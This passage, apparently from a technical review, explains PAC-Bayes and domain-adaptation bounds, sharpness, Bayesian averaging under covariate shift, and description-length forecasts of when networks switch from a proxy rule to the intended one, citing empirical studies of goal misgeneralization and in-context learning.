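Suppose the training error is 1%, the divergence is 5,000 nats and there are 50,000 training examples. At 95% confidence, ln(n/δ) is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The square-root term is √(5,015.8/99,999) ≈ 0.224, and adding the training error gives a bound of about 23%. Nearly all of the bound comes from the divergence. Reducing the allowed chance that the bound fails from one in twenty to one in a million would raise it by only about 0.02 percentage points.

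The true error could be far below 23%, and other versions of the bound are tighter. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, use one by the mathematician Olivier Catoni:

R(ρ) ≤ ω/(1 − e^(−ω)) × [R̂(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (nω)]

The number ω has to be fixed in advance. With ω = 2.6, the same figures give about 14%. Both versions assume that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that new examples come from that same distribution.

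### Two rules with the same bound

Two randomized predictors can get the same bound even if one draws only networks that follow the intended rule and the other draws only networks that follow the proxy. If both have a training error of 1% and a divergence of 5,000 nats, both get a bound of 23%, even if the second is wrong on every input where the two rules disagree. The bound can still be correct, because such inputs may be too rare in the training distribution to affect the error noticeably. If the rules disagree on half the test inputs, following the proxy adds 50 percentage points to the error.

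When the divergences differ, the rule with the larger prior volume gets the better guarantee. If ρ is the prior restricted to a region U, the divergence is ln(1/P(U)). In the earlier example with 20 switches, "go right" has a prior volume of 1/32 and "get the coin" has 1/256, so their divergences are about 3.5 and 5.5 nats. The bound is therefore lower for the proxy, "go right".

For large networks, McAllester's bound is nearly the same for two rules even when the posterior strongly favors one of them. With 50,000 examples and a gap of 2 in local learning coefficient, the leading term of the free energy formula gives the simpler rule an advantage of 21.6 nats, or odds of 2.5 billion to one. Adding 21.6 nats to a divergence of 5,000 nats raises the bound by only about 0.05 percentage points. This is because the bound concerns average error per example, so it divides the divergence by roughly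 the number of examples, while the posterior odds depend on the total difference in free energy.

The two quantities are nevertheless close relatives. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, measure error by the negative log-likelihood and assume that it stays between fixed limits. With a suitable setting, minimizing Catoni's bound then means choosing ρ to minimize

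n × (average training loss under ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)

The Bayesian posterior minimizes this sum. By Bayes' theorem, ln[p(w | D)/p(w)] equals ln p(D | w) − ln p(D). The ln p(D | w) term cancels the training loss, which leaves −ln p(D), the negative log marginal likelihood, or evidence. So if two models have the same number of examples and the same limits on the loss, the one with higher evidence has the smaller bound.

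The theorem doesn't make evidence a reliable guide to performance, because it connects evidence only to an upper bound, and a model with a lower bound can still have a higher error. This is compatible with the negative correlations that Lotfi and colleagues found between evidence and test accuracy. The bound can also be loose however much data there is. If the loss lies between 0 and 5 nats and the negative log evidence is 0.1 nats per example, the bound on the expected loss is about 0.48 nats even with unlimited data. Germain and colleagues also give a version whose gap disappears as data accumulate, but the posterior that minimizes it is a tempered one rather than the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

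### Bounds for a new distribution

*Domain adaptation* is the problem of learning from labelled examples from one distribution, the source, to predict well on another, the target, when only unlabelled inputs from the target are available. Germain and colleagues derive two PAC-Bayes bounds for this problem, both for binary classification.

Draw two networks independently from ρ and give them the same input. They may both be right or both be wrong. If exactly one is wrong, they disagree. The expected number of mistakes is twice the error rate, so

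R(ρ) = ½ d(ρ) + e(ρ)

where d is the probability that the two networks disagree and e, the *joint error*, is the probability that both are wrong. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. Writing S for the source and T for the target, the first bound is

R_T(ρ) ≤ R_S(ρ) + ½ |d_T(ρ) − d_S(ρ)| + |e_T(ρ) − e_S(ρ)|

The first added term is half the change in disagreement, which developers can estimate from unlabelled inputs. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) bounds the error of this estimate, again using the divergence from the prior. The second added term is the change in joint error, which they can estimate only with target labels. Germain and colleagues usually assume this term is small and leave it out.

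For a proxy, that omitted term can account for all of the error on the target data. Suppose every network fits the source data perfectly, some networks follow the proxy and the rest follow the intended rule, and the two rules differ on half of the target inputs. The table gives the results for different proportions of the two groups.

| Share of ρ on the proxy | Disagreement on target | Joint error on target | Total error on target |
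|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 40.5% | 45% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Disagreement is the same whether networks that follow the proxy make up 10% or 90% of ρ, although the error is nine times as high in the second case. If every network follows the proxy, there is no disagreement.

Unlabelled data can still reveal that ρ contains more than one rule. The inputs on which the rules disagree are discriminating inputs, and a developer can find them without having thought of either rule. Someone then has to label a few of them. This only works if training or sampling produces both rules, because a hundred networks that have all learned to go right will still agree about where to go when the coin moves.

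Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, introduced the second bound, which handles the joint error differently:

R_T(ρ) ≤ ½ d_T(ρ) + β × e_S(ρ)^(1 − 1/q) + η

Here β measures how much more probable certain examples are in the target than in the source, and q is an adjustable constant. As q goes to infinity, β becomes the largest ratio of target probability to source probability, and the exponent becomes 1. The term η is the probability of drawing a target example that could never occur in the source, multiplied by the worst error that any available network could have on such examples.

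Suppose again that discriminating inputs make up one in 50,000 source examples and half of the target. The largest ratio is then 25,000. If all the networks follow the proxy and are otherwise perfect, their joint error on the source is 1/50,000, so the bound gives 25,000 × 1/50,000 = 50%, which is their true error on the target. If they all follow the intended rule instead, the bound gives zero. The bound therefore separates the two cases, but only if the developer knows the joint error on the source very precisely. More than a third of training sets with 50,000 examples would contain no discriminating input, and an uncertainty of 0.01 percentage points in the joint error becomes 250 points in the bound.

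If discriminating inputs never occur in the source, they count towards η instead, and η could then be as high as 50%. Neither β nor η depends on ρ, so both are the same for the two rules, and the second bound no longer favours the intended rule.

An assumption about how the two distributions are related can take the place of target labels. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. A developer could then estimate β and η from unlabelled inputs. If every target input could also occur in the source, η is zero, and giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target corrects for the shift. The moved coin is a case of covariate shift, but some of its target inputs could not occur in the source.

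These results concern the average error of networks drawn one at a time. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains, they don't directly limit the error of a majority vote among the networks, which can be up to twice that average.

### Measures that track accuracy in new domains

The main tests of these measures under distribution shift date from 2020 to 2023. The models tested are small by 2026 standards but large enough to show how the measures fail.

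In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three collections of images, each divided into domains, such as handwritten digits rotated by different angles. For each choice of training domains, they trained networks with 100 random settings of batch size, learning rate and other hyperparameters, then tested them on a domain not used in training. The table gives the rank correlation between each of several measures and the error in that new domain, where 1 means a perfect ranking. The last column combines each measure with the error on held-out data from the training domains, using one formula for all the datasets.

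| Measure | Alone | With held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of predictions on new inputs (entropy) | 0.734 | 0.777 |
| Error on held-out data from the training domains | 0.712 | – |
| Sensitivity of the output to changes in the input | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| Distance between training and new inputs (HΔH-divergence) | 0.154 | 0.336 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 |

*Sharpness* is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. It was nearly useless alone, and adding it to held-out error did not improve the ranking.

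The study also tested the theory behind the distance measure. A bound by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which the PAC-Bayes bounds later built on, adds up the error on the training domains, the distance between the old and new inputs, and the error of the best single classifier for both the old and new domains. One version of the whole bound had a correlation of 0.496 with the actual error. But computing the last term requires labels from the new domain, which a developer doesn't have, and without that term the correlation fell to 0.136.

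The distance estimates were noisy, and Vedantam and colleagues also identify a problem that better estimates wouldn't fix. If a classifier can easily tell photographs from sketches, the distance between them is large, even when the same rule for recognizing a dog works on both. The bound is correct in such a case, but its value doesn't track the error.

Entropy did best overall. Its correlation was 0.853 for the rotated digits, against 0.744 for held-out error, but it did worse than held-out error on the other two collections. It is also a doubtful warning sign that a network has learned a proxy. A network whose behavior breaks down may well be uncertain, but one that confidently heads right when the coin has moved would have low entropy.

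Held-out error can't distinguish between rules that agree on the training distribution, even though it predicted performance on the new domain well. It predicted well because the hyperparameters varied so widely that some networks were better than others on both domains.

### Networks with equal test accuracy

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that perform similarly on ordinary test data. It calls a training pipeline *underspecified* if the pipeline could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

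Their simplest example is an epidemic model in which two quantities are unknown, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and how long they remain infectious. Early in an epidemic, the case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a two-day period. The two settings fit the early data equally well, but at the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once under the first and about 4.5% under the second.

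When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value for the infectious period. A Bayesian forecast would depend on the prior for that period. Neither the starting value nor the prior comes from the case counts, so more early counts wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Epidemiologists resolve it with outside information, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

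In another example, which uses real data, the researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants fall into clusters that nearly always occur together, so each model used one variant from each cluster, and the models differed in which ones they used. The models performed about equally well on British people from the same population as the training data. Their performance varied much more on a second group, whom the study labels "non-British", and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Every model used the same number of variants, so a penalty on the number of features couldn't have identified the models that would transfer well.

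The researchers found the same pattern in large image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points, but their performance under distribution shift was much less predictable.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended rule. In one medical case, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, so a classifier that used the marks could fit the labels better than one that ignored them. The better fit then gives the proxy an advantage in Bayesian evidence that grows with every batch of data, whereas ambiguous data give it no such advantage.

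### Sharpness under distribution shift

Networks that differ only in their random seeds share an architecture, a prior and a dataset, so the model's marginal likelihood is the same for all of them. Only a measure that depends on the particular weights each run produced could predict which networks will fail.

Sharpness is one such measure, and there are reasons to expect it to work when the test data change. A change in the data shifts the loss surface slightly, and the loss at a flat minimum should stay low after a small shift. Flatness also helps tighten PAC-Bayes bounds. If small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, ρ can spread over a wide region without increasing the training error, which brings it closer to a broad prior.

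Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* using *adaptive sharpness*, which changes each weight in proportion to its size. This corrects an old flaw in ordinary sharpness, which can change when a neuron's weights are rescaled even if the function stays the same.

Their most relevant test used 50 copies of BERT, a language model, which another group had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed between copies. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences but differed greatly on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that use shortcuts such as counting shared words. Accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

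The researchers examined 72 versions of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Most had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different hyperparameters. The flatter networks consistently had higher error on altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects. This seems to be because large learning rates led to flatter solutions but also did more to change the more robust features CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset. For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet alone, the correlation was close to zero or negative.

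Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested whether large datasets, the transformer architecture or incomplete training explained their earlier results. They trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on small photographs, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among convolutional networks that used the same kind of data augmentation, sharpness predicted test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

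A much simpler model helps to explain the inconsistency. For a linear predictor whose coefficients are each a product of two weights, average sharpness, suitably scaled, equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Suppose two solutions fit the data, one using a single feature with a coefficient of 2 and the other using four features with coefficients of 0.8. Average sharpness favours the first solution (2 against 3.2), while worst-case sharpness favours the second (0.8 against 2). Average sharpness is the better guide if only a few features matter, and worst-case sharpness is better if many do, so choosing between them requires information about the task that neither measure provides.

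These are failures of sharpness, and they don't show how well local volume or evidence would do. Sharpness and volume can rank two solutions differently even when both have equal loss and only two weights. If the curvatures of the loss are 100 and 0.01 around the first solution, and 10 and 10 around the second, the first is sharper both in its worst direction and on average. But volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the curvatures, which is 1 for the first and 100 for the second, so the first has ten times the volume. In networks with millions of weights, a few steep directions can dominate sharpness, while the flat directions contribute most of the volume. Using sharpness as a quick estimate of volume may therefore reverse the ranking.

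### Bayesian averaging under covariate shift

An experiment in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) comes much closer to testing the posterior itself. It compares two ways to use the posterior. One averages the predictions of many networks sampled from it. The other uses the single most probable setting of the weights, which ordinary training with a penalty on large weights approximates. The paper samples the networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which needs a lot of computation but follows the posterior much more closely than a Laplace approximation does.

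The Bayesian average was about five percentage points more accurate than the single network on ordinary photographs. On heavily pixelated photographs of the same kind, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network. Smaller networks gave similar results. With networks trained on handwritten digits, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing when the researchers added fog to the images or changed their brightness, while an average of ten ordinarily trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

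The researchers traced the problem to weights that have no effect on the training data. In the MNIST digits, the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every image. The weights on these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so the data give no information about them and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, each network sampled from the posterior multiplies that noise by random weights. With the prior variance of 1/100 used in these experiments, 100 such pixels at full brightness add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to each neuron's input. Ordinary training avoids this because the penalty on large weights pushes the unused ones to zero.

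The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs never varies in training. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data constrain only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights stays random, and it affects the prediction when those two pixels differ in a test image. Izmailov and colleagues proved this for any such linear relationship. They also confirmed that noise in directions where the training images hardly vary harms the Bayesian average but not the single network.

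The problem comes from the combination of prior and data, so a better approximation to the posterior wouldn't fix it. Several cruder methods, including averages of ordinarily trained networks, did better because they stay close to the most probable weights. With only 100 steps per experiment, the sampler may have missed parts of the posterior, but the proof about unused weights doesn't depend on the sampler.

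The Occam factor doesn't penalize unused weights, so the evidence doesn't distinguish networks that ignore the corner pixels from networks that respond strongly to them. The robust networks, in which all of those weights are near zero, occupy a tiny share of the posterior, so volume alone wouldn't predict that training finds them. Ordinary training finds them only because the explicit penalty shrinks the unused weights, which would otherwise keep their random starting values.

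To address this, the researchers replaced the prior on the first layer's weights with a Gaussian prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. In directions where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so those weights stay close to zero. This prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. With the same sampling method, it made the Bayesian average much more robust, often about as good as the average of ten ordinary networks. On some corruptions, the Bayesian average still did worse than a single network.

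Corrupted images differ from a proxy because corruption adds noise that was absent in training. In an appendix, Izmailov and colleagues tested the opposite case with Shift-MNIST, where ten added pixels perfectly identify the digit in every training image but the test images lack this signal. A network can learn the digit's shape or rely on the added pixels. The table gives the test accuracy of a fully connected network and a convolutional one.

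| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Single most probable network | 88.70% | 48.63% |
| Average of ten ordinary networks | 88.73% | 72.99% |
| Bayesian average, standard prior | 90.83% | 64.27% |
| Bayesian average, changed prior | 86.95% | 64.41% |

With the standard prior, the Bayesian average beat the single network on both architectures, so averaging over the posterior isn't always harmful when the data change. The changed prior, which had worked well against noise, didn't help. The ten added pixels vary a lot in training, so this prior allows large weights on them. Large weights on those pixels make the network more sensitive when the signal disappears.

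The choice of architecture made more difference than any of the priors. On test images without the pixels, a single trained network with one architecture lost little accuracy, while a single network with the other was wrong more than half the time. But these images lacked the signal and didn't contain a misleading one, so the accuracies measure how much the networks relied on the pixels, not how the posterior is divided between networks that read the pixels and networks that recognize the digit.

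## Forecasting which rule a network will learn from description length

Most of the measures tested so far give a single score to a whole model or trained network. To forecast which of two rules training will find, a developer needs a score for each rule. Marty and colleagues score a rule by the number of bits needed to describe it and then encode the training labels with it. They use these scores to predict how many training examples a network needs before it switches from one rule to another.

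### Model cost and data cost

In a two-part code, which sends the model first and then the labels, the expected length of the message for a rule p with N training examples is

cost(p) = L(p) + N × [H + KL(p)]

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. H is the average number of bits needed to encode each label using the true probabilities, which may still leave the label uncertain. KL(p) is the average number of extra bits per label needed when using the rule's predictions instead. H is the same for every rule, so the rule that gives the shortest total description minimizes L(p) + N × KL(p).

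Each rule's cost is a straight line in N. Suppose the proxy takes 50 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while the intended rule takes 1,050 bits and wastes nothing. With 1,000 examples, the proxy costs 550 bits and the intended rule 1,050. With 10,000 examples, the proxy costs 5,050 bits and the intended rule still costs 1,050. The lines cross at

N* = [L(intended) − L(proxy)] / [KL(proxy) − KL(intended)] = 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000

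If the two rules fit the data equally well, the denominator is zero and the lines are parallel. The rule with the shorter description then keeps the shorter total description length no matter how much data the developer collects, as in the free energy formula.

The forecast is that a network trained on N examples will follow whichever rule has the shortest description length at that N. Coding theory alone doesn't justify this assumption about gradient descent.

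### Reading model cost from a learning curve

Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by prequential coding in blocks:

1. They choose training set sizes that grow exponentially, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.
2. They score the first block of labels with an untrained network.
3. They train a network on the first block until it converges, and score the second block with it.
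4. They train another network from scratch on the first two blocks, score the third block, and continue in this way to the end.
5. They subtract the final network's loss from the loss on each label and add up the differences.

The sum is the model cost. The table works through an invented example in which the final network's loss is 0.10 bits per label.

| Labels scored | Examples trained on | Loss per label (bits) | Excess per label | Excess for the block |
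|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 11–100 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 63 |
| 101–1,000 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 180 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 180 |

The model's description length is 432 bits. This is the area between the learning curve and its final level, so a rule is simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples.

Alice only ever sends labels, so it isn't obvious that this area measures the model. Yang and colleagues prove a version of the claim for a related quantity, the *regret*, which subtracts the final network's loss on its own training labels. On average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, in a code suited to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce on those inputs. The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as much probability as someone would if they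 inferred the labels from the inputs and the final weights. This condition fails if the network underfits, or if it memorizes so strongly that its weights nearly identify the labels. Of the 99 networks they trained on CIFAR-100, three badly underfitted ones had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final network's loss on held-out data, which is closer to what Marty and colleagues do. The paper proves that the difference is non-negative on average as long as no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new data. Training for too long can break this condition. The difference also depends on the optimizer and the order of the examples, so it describes a training procedure as well as a rule. That makes it suitable for forecasts about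 the same procedure, but it may change with another architecture.

A rule's description length also depends on where the learning curve stops. For a Bayesian learner, an excess loss of about λ/n on the nth example adds up to about λ log N over N examples, which is the simplicity penalty in the free energy formula, so the description length keeps growing with N. Marty and colleagues deal with this by including partly trained versions of each rule among the candidates. In the example above, stopping at 1,000 examples gives a rougher model that takes about 232 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.12 bits per label. Sending this model and the labels takes fewer bits in total than using the final model until there are 10,000 labels to send.

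### Coloured digits with three cues

To test the forecast, Marty and colleagues built a set of images from handwritten digits. The task is to decide whether the digit is at least 5. Each image contains up to three cues:

- **Digit shape** determines the label, apart from any labels the researchers flip at random. Using the shape is the intended rule.
- **Colour** depends on the label and on which of two "environments" the image belongs to. In one environment, high digits are red and low digits green. In the other, the colours are reversed.
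- **A watermark**, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right-hand edge, comes from a separate bank of random patterns for each environment. It identifies the environment, and so how to interpret the colour.

In Scenario A, a quarter of the images come from one environment and the rest from the other. Colour alone therefore predicts 75% of the labels, and encoding the labels using colour takes about 0.81 bits each. There are no watermarks or flipped labels, so a network that has fully learned the shapes can predict every label. Colour is the simple proxy, and the forecast is that networks will use it until they have enough data for the bits saved on labels to outweigh the extra bits needed to learn the shapes.

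In Scenario B, the environments are equally common, so colour alone doesn't help predict the label. The researchers flip 15% of the labels, so shape predicts only 85% of them, and encoding each label given shape takes about 0.61 bits. A network that memorizes all 100 watermarks can combine them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. This watermark rule fits the labels better than the shape rule but is more complex.

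The researchers measure the description length of a rule by shuffling the other cues across the training images. If they shuffle the colours, for example, a network can only do well by learning the shapes, and they calculate the description length of the shape rule from its learning curve. They then measure that network's loss on held-out images from the original mixture to get the description length per label under that rule. At each N, they forecast that a network will learn the rule with the shortest total description length.

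Separately, they train networks on the original images, with all the cues in place, at many different training set sizes. To measure how much a network relies on a cue, they shuffle that cue among the test images and record how far accuracy falls. The observed switching point is the training set size at which shuffling one cue starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

### Predicted and observed switching points

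In both scenarios, the predicted switch coincided with the observed one. Marty and colleagues then varied how often colour misled, how many labels they flipped and the number of watermarks. Across all these configurations, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable, and stopped using shape sooner when more labels contradicted it. More watermarks delayed the switch to the watermark rule, according to the paper's text and theory, though a figure caption gives the opposite direction.

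The predicted switching points correlate with the observed ones and are also close to them in value. The closeness is more impressive, because the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were wrong by the same factor. The researchers didn't tune the forecast to the switching points they were trying to predict.

The predicted rule is the one whose own learning curve has accumulated less loss after N examples. This is because, for any single cue, the version of the rule with the shortest total description at N examples is the network trained on N examples, and its total description length is the area under the learning curve up to that point. The derivation assumes that shuffling the other cues doesn't change the loss for the cue itself.

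That suggests comparing the compression forecast with a simpler one, which picks the rule with the lower current loss. If colour takes 0.81 bits per label from the start, while shape takes 1 bit for the first 100 labels and 0.7 after that, the simpler forecast puts the switch from colour to shape at 100 examples, and the compression forecast puts it at about 273. Testing the two against each other would show whether compression explains the switch, or whether networks just tend to use whichever cue they could learn best on its own.

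### Why more data can help and then hurt

Scenario A sets a minimum amount of data for learning the intended rule, and Scenario B sets a maximum. Below the minimum, the network hasn't seen enough exceptions to the colour rule to justify learning shapes. Above the maximum, the small reduction in description length for each label adds up to more than the length added by memorizing the watermarks. In Scenario B, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate training set sizes and then fell. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes protect a network from learning an unreliable rule.

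The later harm occurs because some training labels contradict the intended rule, as with the ink marks around skin lesions. If nobody flipped any labels in Scenario B, shape would predict them perfectly and using the watermarks would not shorten the description, so the theory predicts that the network would never switch. Correcting the labels would be a better remedy than withholding data, at least where someone can tell which labels are wrong.

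### What the forecast requires

The researchers knew all the cues in advance because they had put them there. Like the free energy formula, the forecast compares only the rules it is given.

Measuring a rule's description length also requires data that isolate the rule. Images in which shape predicts the label and colour doesn't provide many inputs that distinguish the shape rule from the colour rule. But a developer who has these images could train on them, and the colour rule would then not help the network predict the labels. Similarly, measuring the description length of "get the coin" would require CoinRun levels with the coin in random places, and training on those levels would mostly prevent the failure. The forecast could still be useful if a developer can isolate the cues in a small artificial dataset but not in the real one. It would take a lot of computation, since every point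 on a learning curve requires training a new network, so the experiments used small images and networks with only two hidden layers.

The candidate rules also used separate cues, so the theory predicts an abrupt change from one rule to another. Real networks changed gradually, and near the switching point they used both cues. Marty and colleagues expect such blends to matter more in realistic tasks, where many features are partly predictive and hard to separate.

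Finally, the training data in the main example were much less ambiguous than in typical goal misgeneralization. Colour pointed the wrong way in a quarter of the images. If it did so in only 2%, encoding each label from colour would take about 0.14 bits instead of 0.81, and overcoming the same gap in model description length would take nearly six times as many examples. In the earlier case, where one example in 50,000 distinguishes the rules and the proxy loses 5 nats on it, overcoming a gap of 1,000 bits would take about seven million examples. The benchmark includes settings where colour is almost perfectly reliable, but none where exceptions are nearly as rare as one in 50,000.

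### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, apply similar reasoning to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to adapt to the examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They trained small transformers on three kinds of task. In the simplest, each training sequence is a series of coloured balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network has to predict the next ball.

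There are two sensible ways to do this. The *memorizing predictor* uses the proportions of the D training urns to infer which of them the balls probably came from. The *generalizing predictor* adds one to the count of each colour in the prompt and estimates the proportions from those counts. Suppose there were two training urns, 10% and 60% red, and the prompt contains 40 red balls out of 100 from a new urn. The memorizing predictor gives a 60% probability that the next ball is red, because the 60% urn is by far the better match. The generalizing predictor gives 41/102, or about 40%.

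If the developers want the network to handle new urns, the generalizing predictor is the intended rule. The memorizing predictor does better on the training urns, but it is more complex because it has to store them all. The choice therefore resembles Scenario B, and networks often do generalize first and memorize later.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The weights are the posterior probabilities of the predictors, and after N training steps the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

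log-odds = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on training sequences minus the memorizing predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities, in bits, of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimate each one by compressing the predictor's code and any data it needs, using four standard programs and taking the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's file includes a table of all the urns, so K_M grows with D.

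The second term comes from a *simplicity prior*, which gives a predictor with complexity K a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). The exponent β adjusts how strongly the network penalizes complexity. If β were 0.5, a complexity of 10,000 bits would count as only 100.

The factor γN^(1−α) is the *effective sample size*. An ideal Bayesian learner would use all the evidence in every sequence, but networks learn less efficiently. The researchers assume that a network's loss falls as a power of the number of steps, with exponent α, and calculate how many updates an ideal learner would need for the same total reduction. With α = 0.5, training for a hundred times as many steps provides only ten times as much evidence.

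The network should switch to memorizing when the log-odds reach zero, at

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5, doubling the expression in brackets quadruples the training time. More urns increase the complexity gap and tend to reduce the difference in loss, so the formula predicts that the switching time will grow faster than the number of urns. The experiments confirmed this over most of the range.

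### How well the posterior odds fit, and where they fail

Wurgaft and colleagues found α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the outputs of trained networks, separately for each of 72 settings of the task and architecture. Each setting had 11 training runs, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, and the researchers compared the formula's predictions with the networks' outputs at many points during training. They fitted the numbers on 80% of the combinations of training time and task count, and kept the other 20% for validation.

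The formula fits the networks' outputs very closely. On average, it explained 97% of the variance in the outputs for linear regression. For the urns, the rank correlation with the outputs was 0.97, and for a classification task the agreement score was 0.92. The formula needs only three numbers per setting, while an earlier method that fitted the weights of the average directly would have needed more than 900. Removing any of the three made the fit worse. Without α, the formula predicted memorization much too early, and without β, it penalized complexity far too heavily.

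The account doesn't cover the start of training, when a network behaves like neither predictor. The researchers apply it only from the point where some blend of the two describes the network reasonably well, and they choose that point by a rule of thumb.

Its measure of complexity failed in three of the classification settings. The two predictors had compressed files of about the same size, and their losses were close when there were few tasks, so the formula predicted little preference for memorizing, but the networks memorized anyway. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those settings. The correction implies that compressed code size can be a poor measure of how simple a predictor is for a transformer to learn.

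The networks also tended to stop short of full memorization, although the formula predicts that they eventually reach it. Lowering the learning rate during training brought them closer to the predicted path, but the effect was fragile. In linear regression, it appeared with a learning-rate warmup of 500 steps but not with one of 5,000. In the longest runs, of two million and ten million steps, the switch came later than predicted.

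These scores cover only new sequences from the training tasks, which is the most important limitation for a developer worried about unfamiliar inputs. Wurgaft and colleagues did measure how the networks performed on new tasks, and saw them generalize and then stop generalizing, but they leave extending the formula to new tasks for later work.

### Are there really two separate rules?

Both forecasts start from a list of distinct rules. Some settings need more than two predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), for example, compares four Bayesian predictors on training sequences. As the training data become more diverse, one of the generalizing predictors overtakes one of the memorizing ones. An architecture's limits could also reverse the ranking that ideal versions of the predictors would have.

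Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether even the memorizing and generalizing predictors are separate. They studied linear regression with kernel machines, which combine fixed features and are simple enough to analyse mathematically. The memorizing predictor is a complicated function of the prompt, and kernel machines learn its simplest terms first. The terms up to third degree approximate the generalizing predictor, so on this account a model that generalizes is at an early stage of learning to memorize.

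Their experiments also show that the number of tasks alone doesn't determine whether a network generalizes or memorizes. They trained 12-layer transformers on 256 regression tasks and adjusted the fourth-order statistics of the set of tasks, which describe how heavy its tails are compared with a bell curve. With an ordinary random set, the network generalized and then began to memorize. When they reduced the difference between these statistics and those of a bell curve to 30% of its usual size, memorization began later, and when they removed the difference, the network generalized throughout training. The compressed size of a table of 256 tasks would hardly change between these sets, and Turnbull and Simon found only a slight difference in the memorizing predictor's loss, so the posterior-odds formula probably wouldn't have predicted the delay. In a more extreme case, a simpler model trained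 on four carefully chosen tasks generalized almost perfectly and hadn't memorized them after a billion samples.

### Fitted and forecast

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive switching points for the urn task without fitting anything to the networks' behaviour. Suppose there are D urns, k colours, and N training sequences of T balls each. Memorizing the urns means estimating about Dk proportions, so it requires the total number of balls, NT, to be well above Dk. The generalizing predictor is a simple linear function of the colour counts, with about k² numbers to learn. It becomes worthwhile at roughly

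N = k² / (2TG)

where G is how much it improves on guessing all colours equally, in nats per ball. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of urns.

With 512 urns, 32 colours and 128 balls per sequence, and taking G as 0.2, the generalizing predictor should appear at around 20 sequences. The memorizing predictor should take over only after well over 128 sequences. With few enough urns, the memorizing predictor should come first. Small transformers followed both scales, and their loss on new urns fell and later rose about where the theory predicted. The researchers don't prove that their argument for the generalizing threshold applies to transformers, so the experiments are the main evidence that it does.

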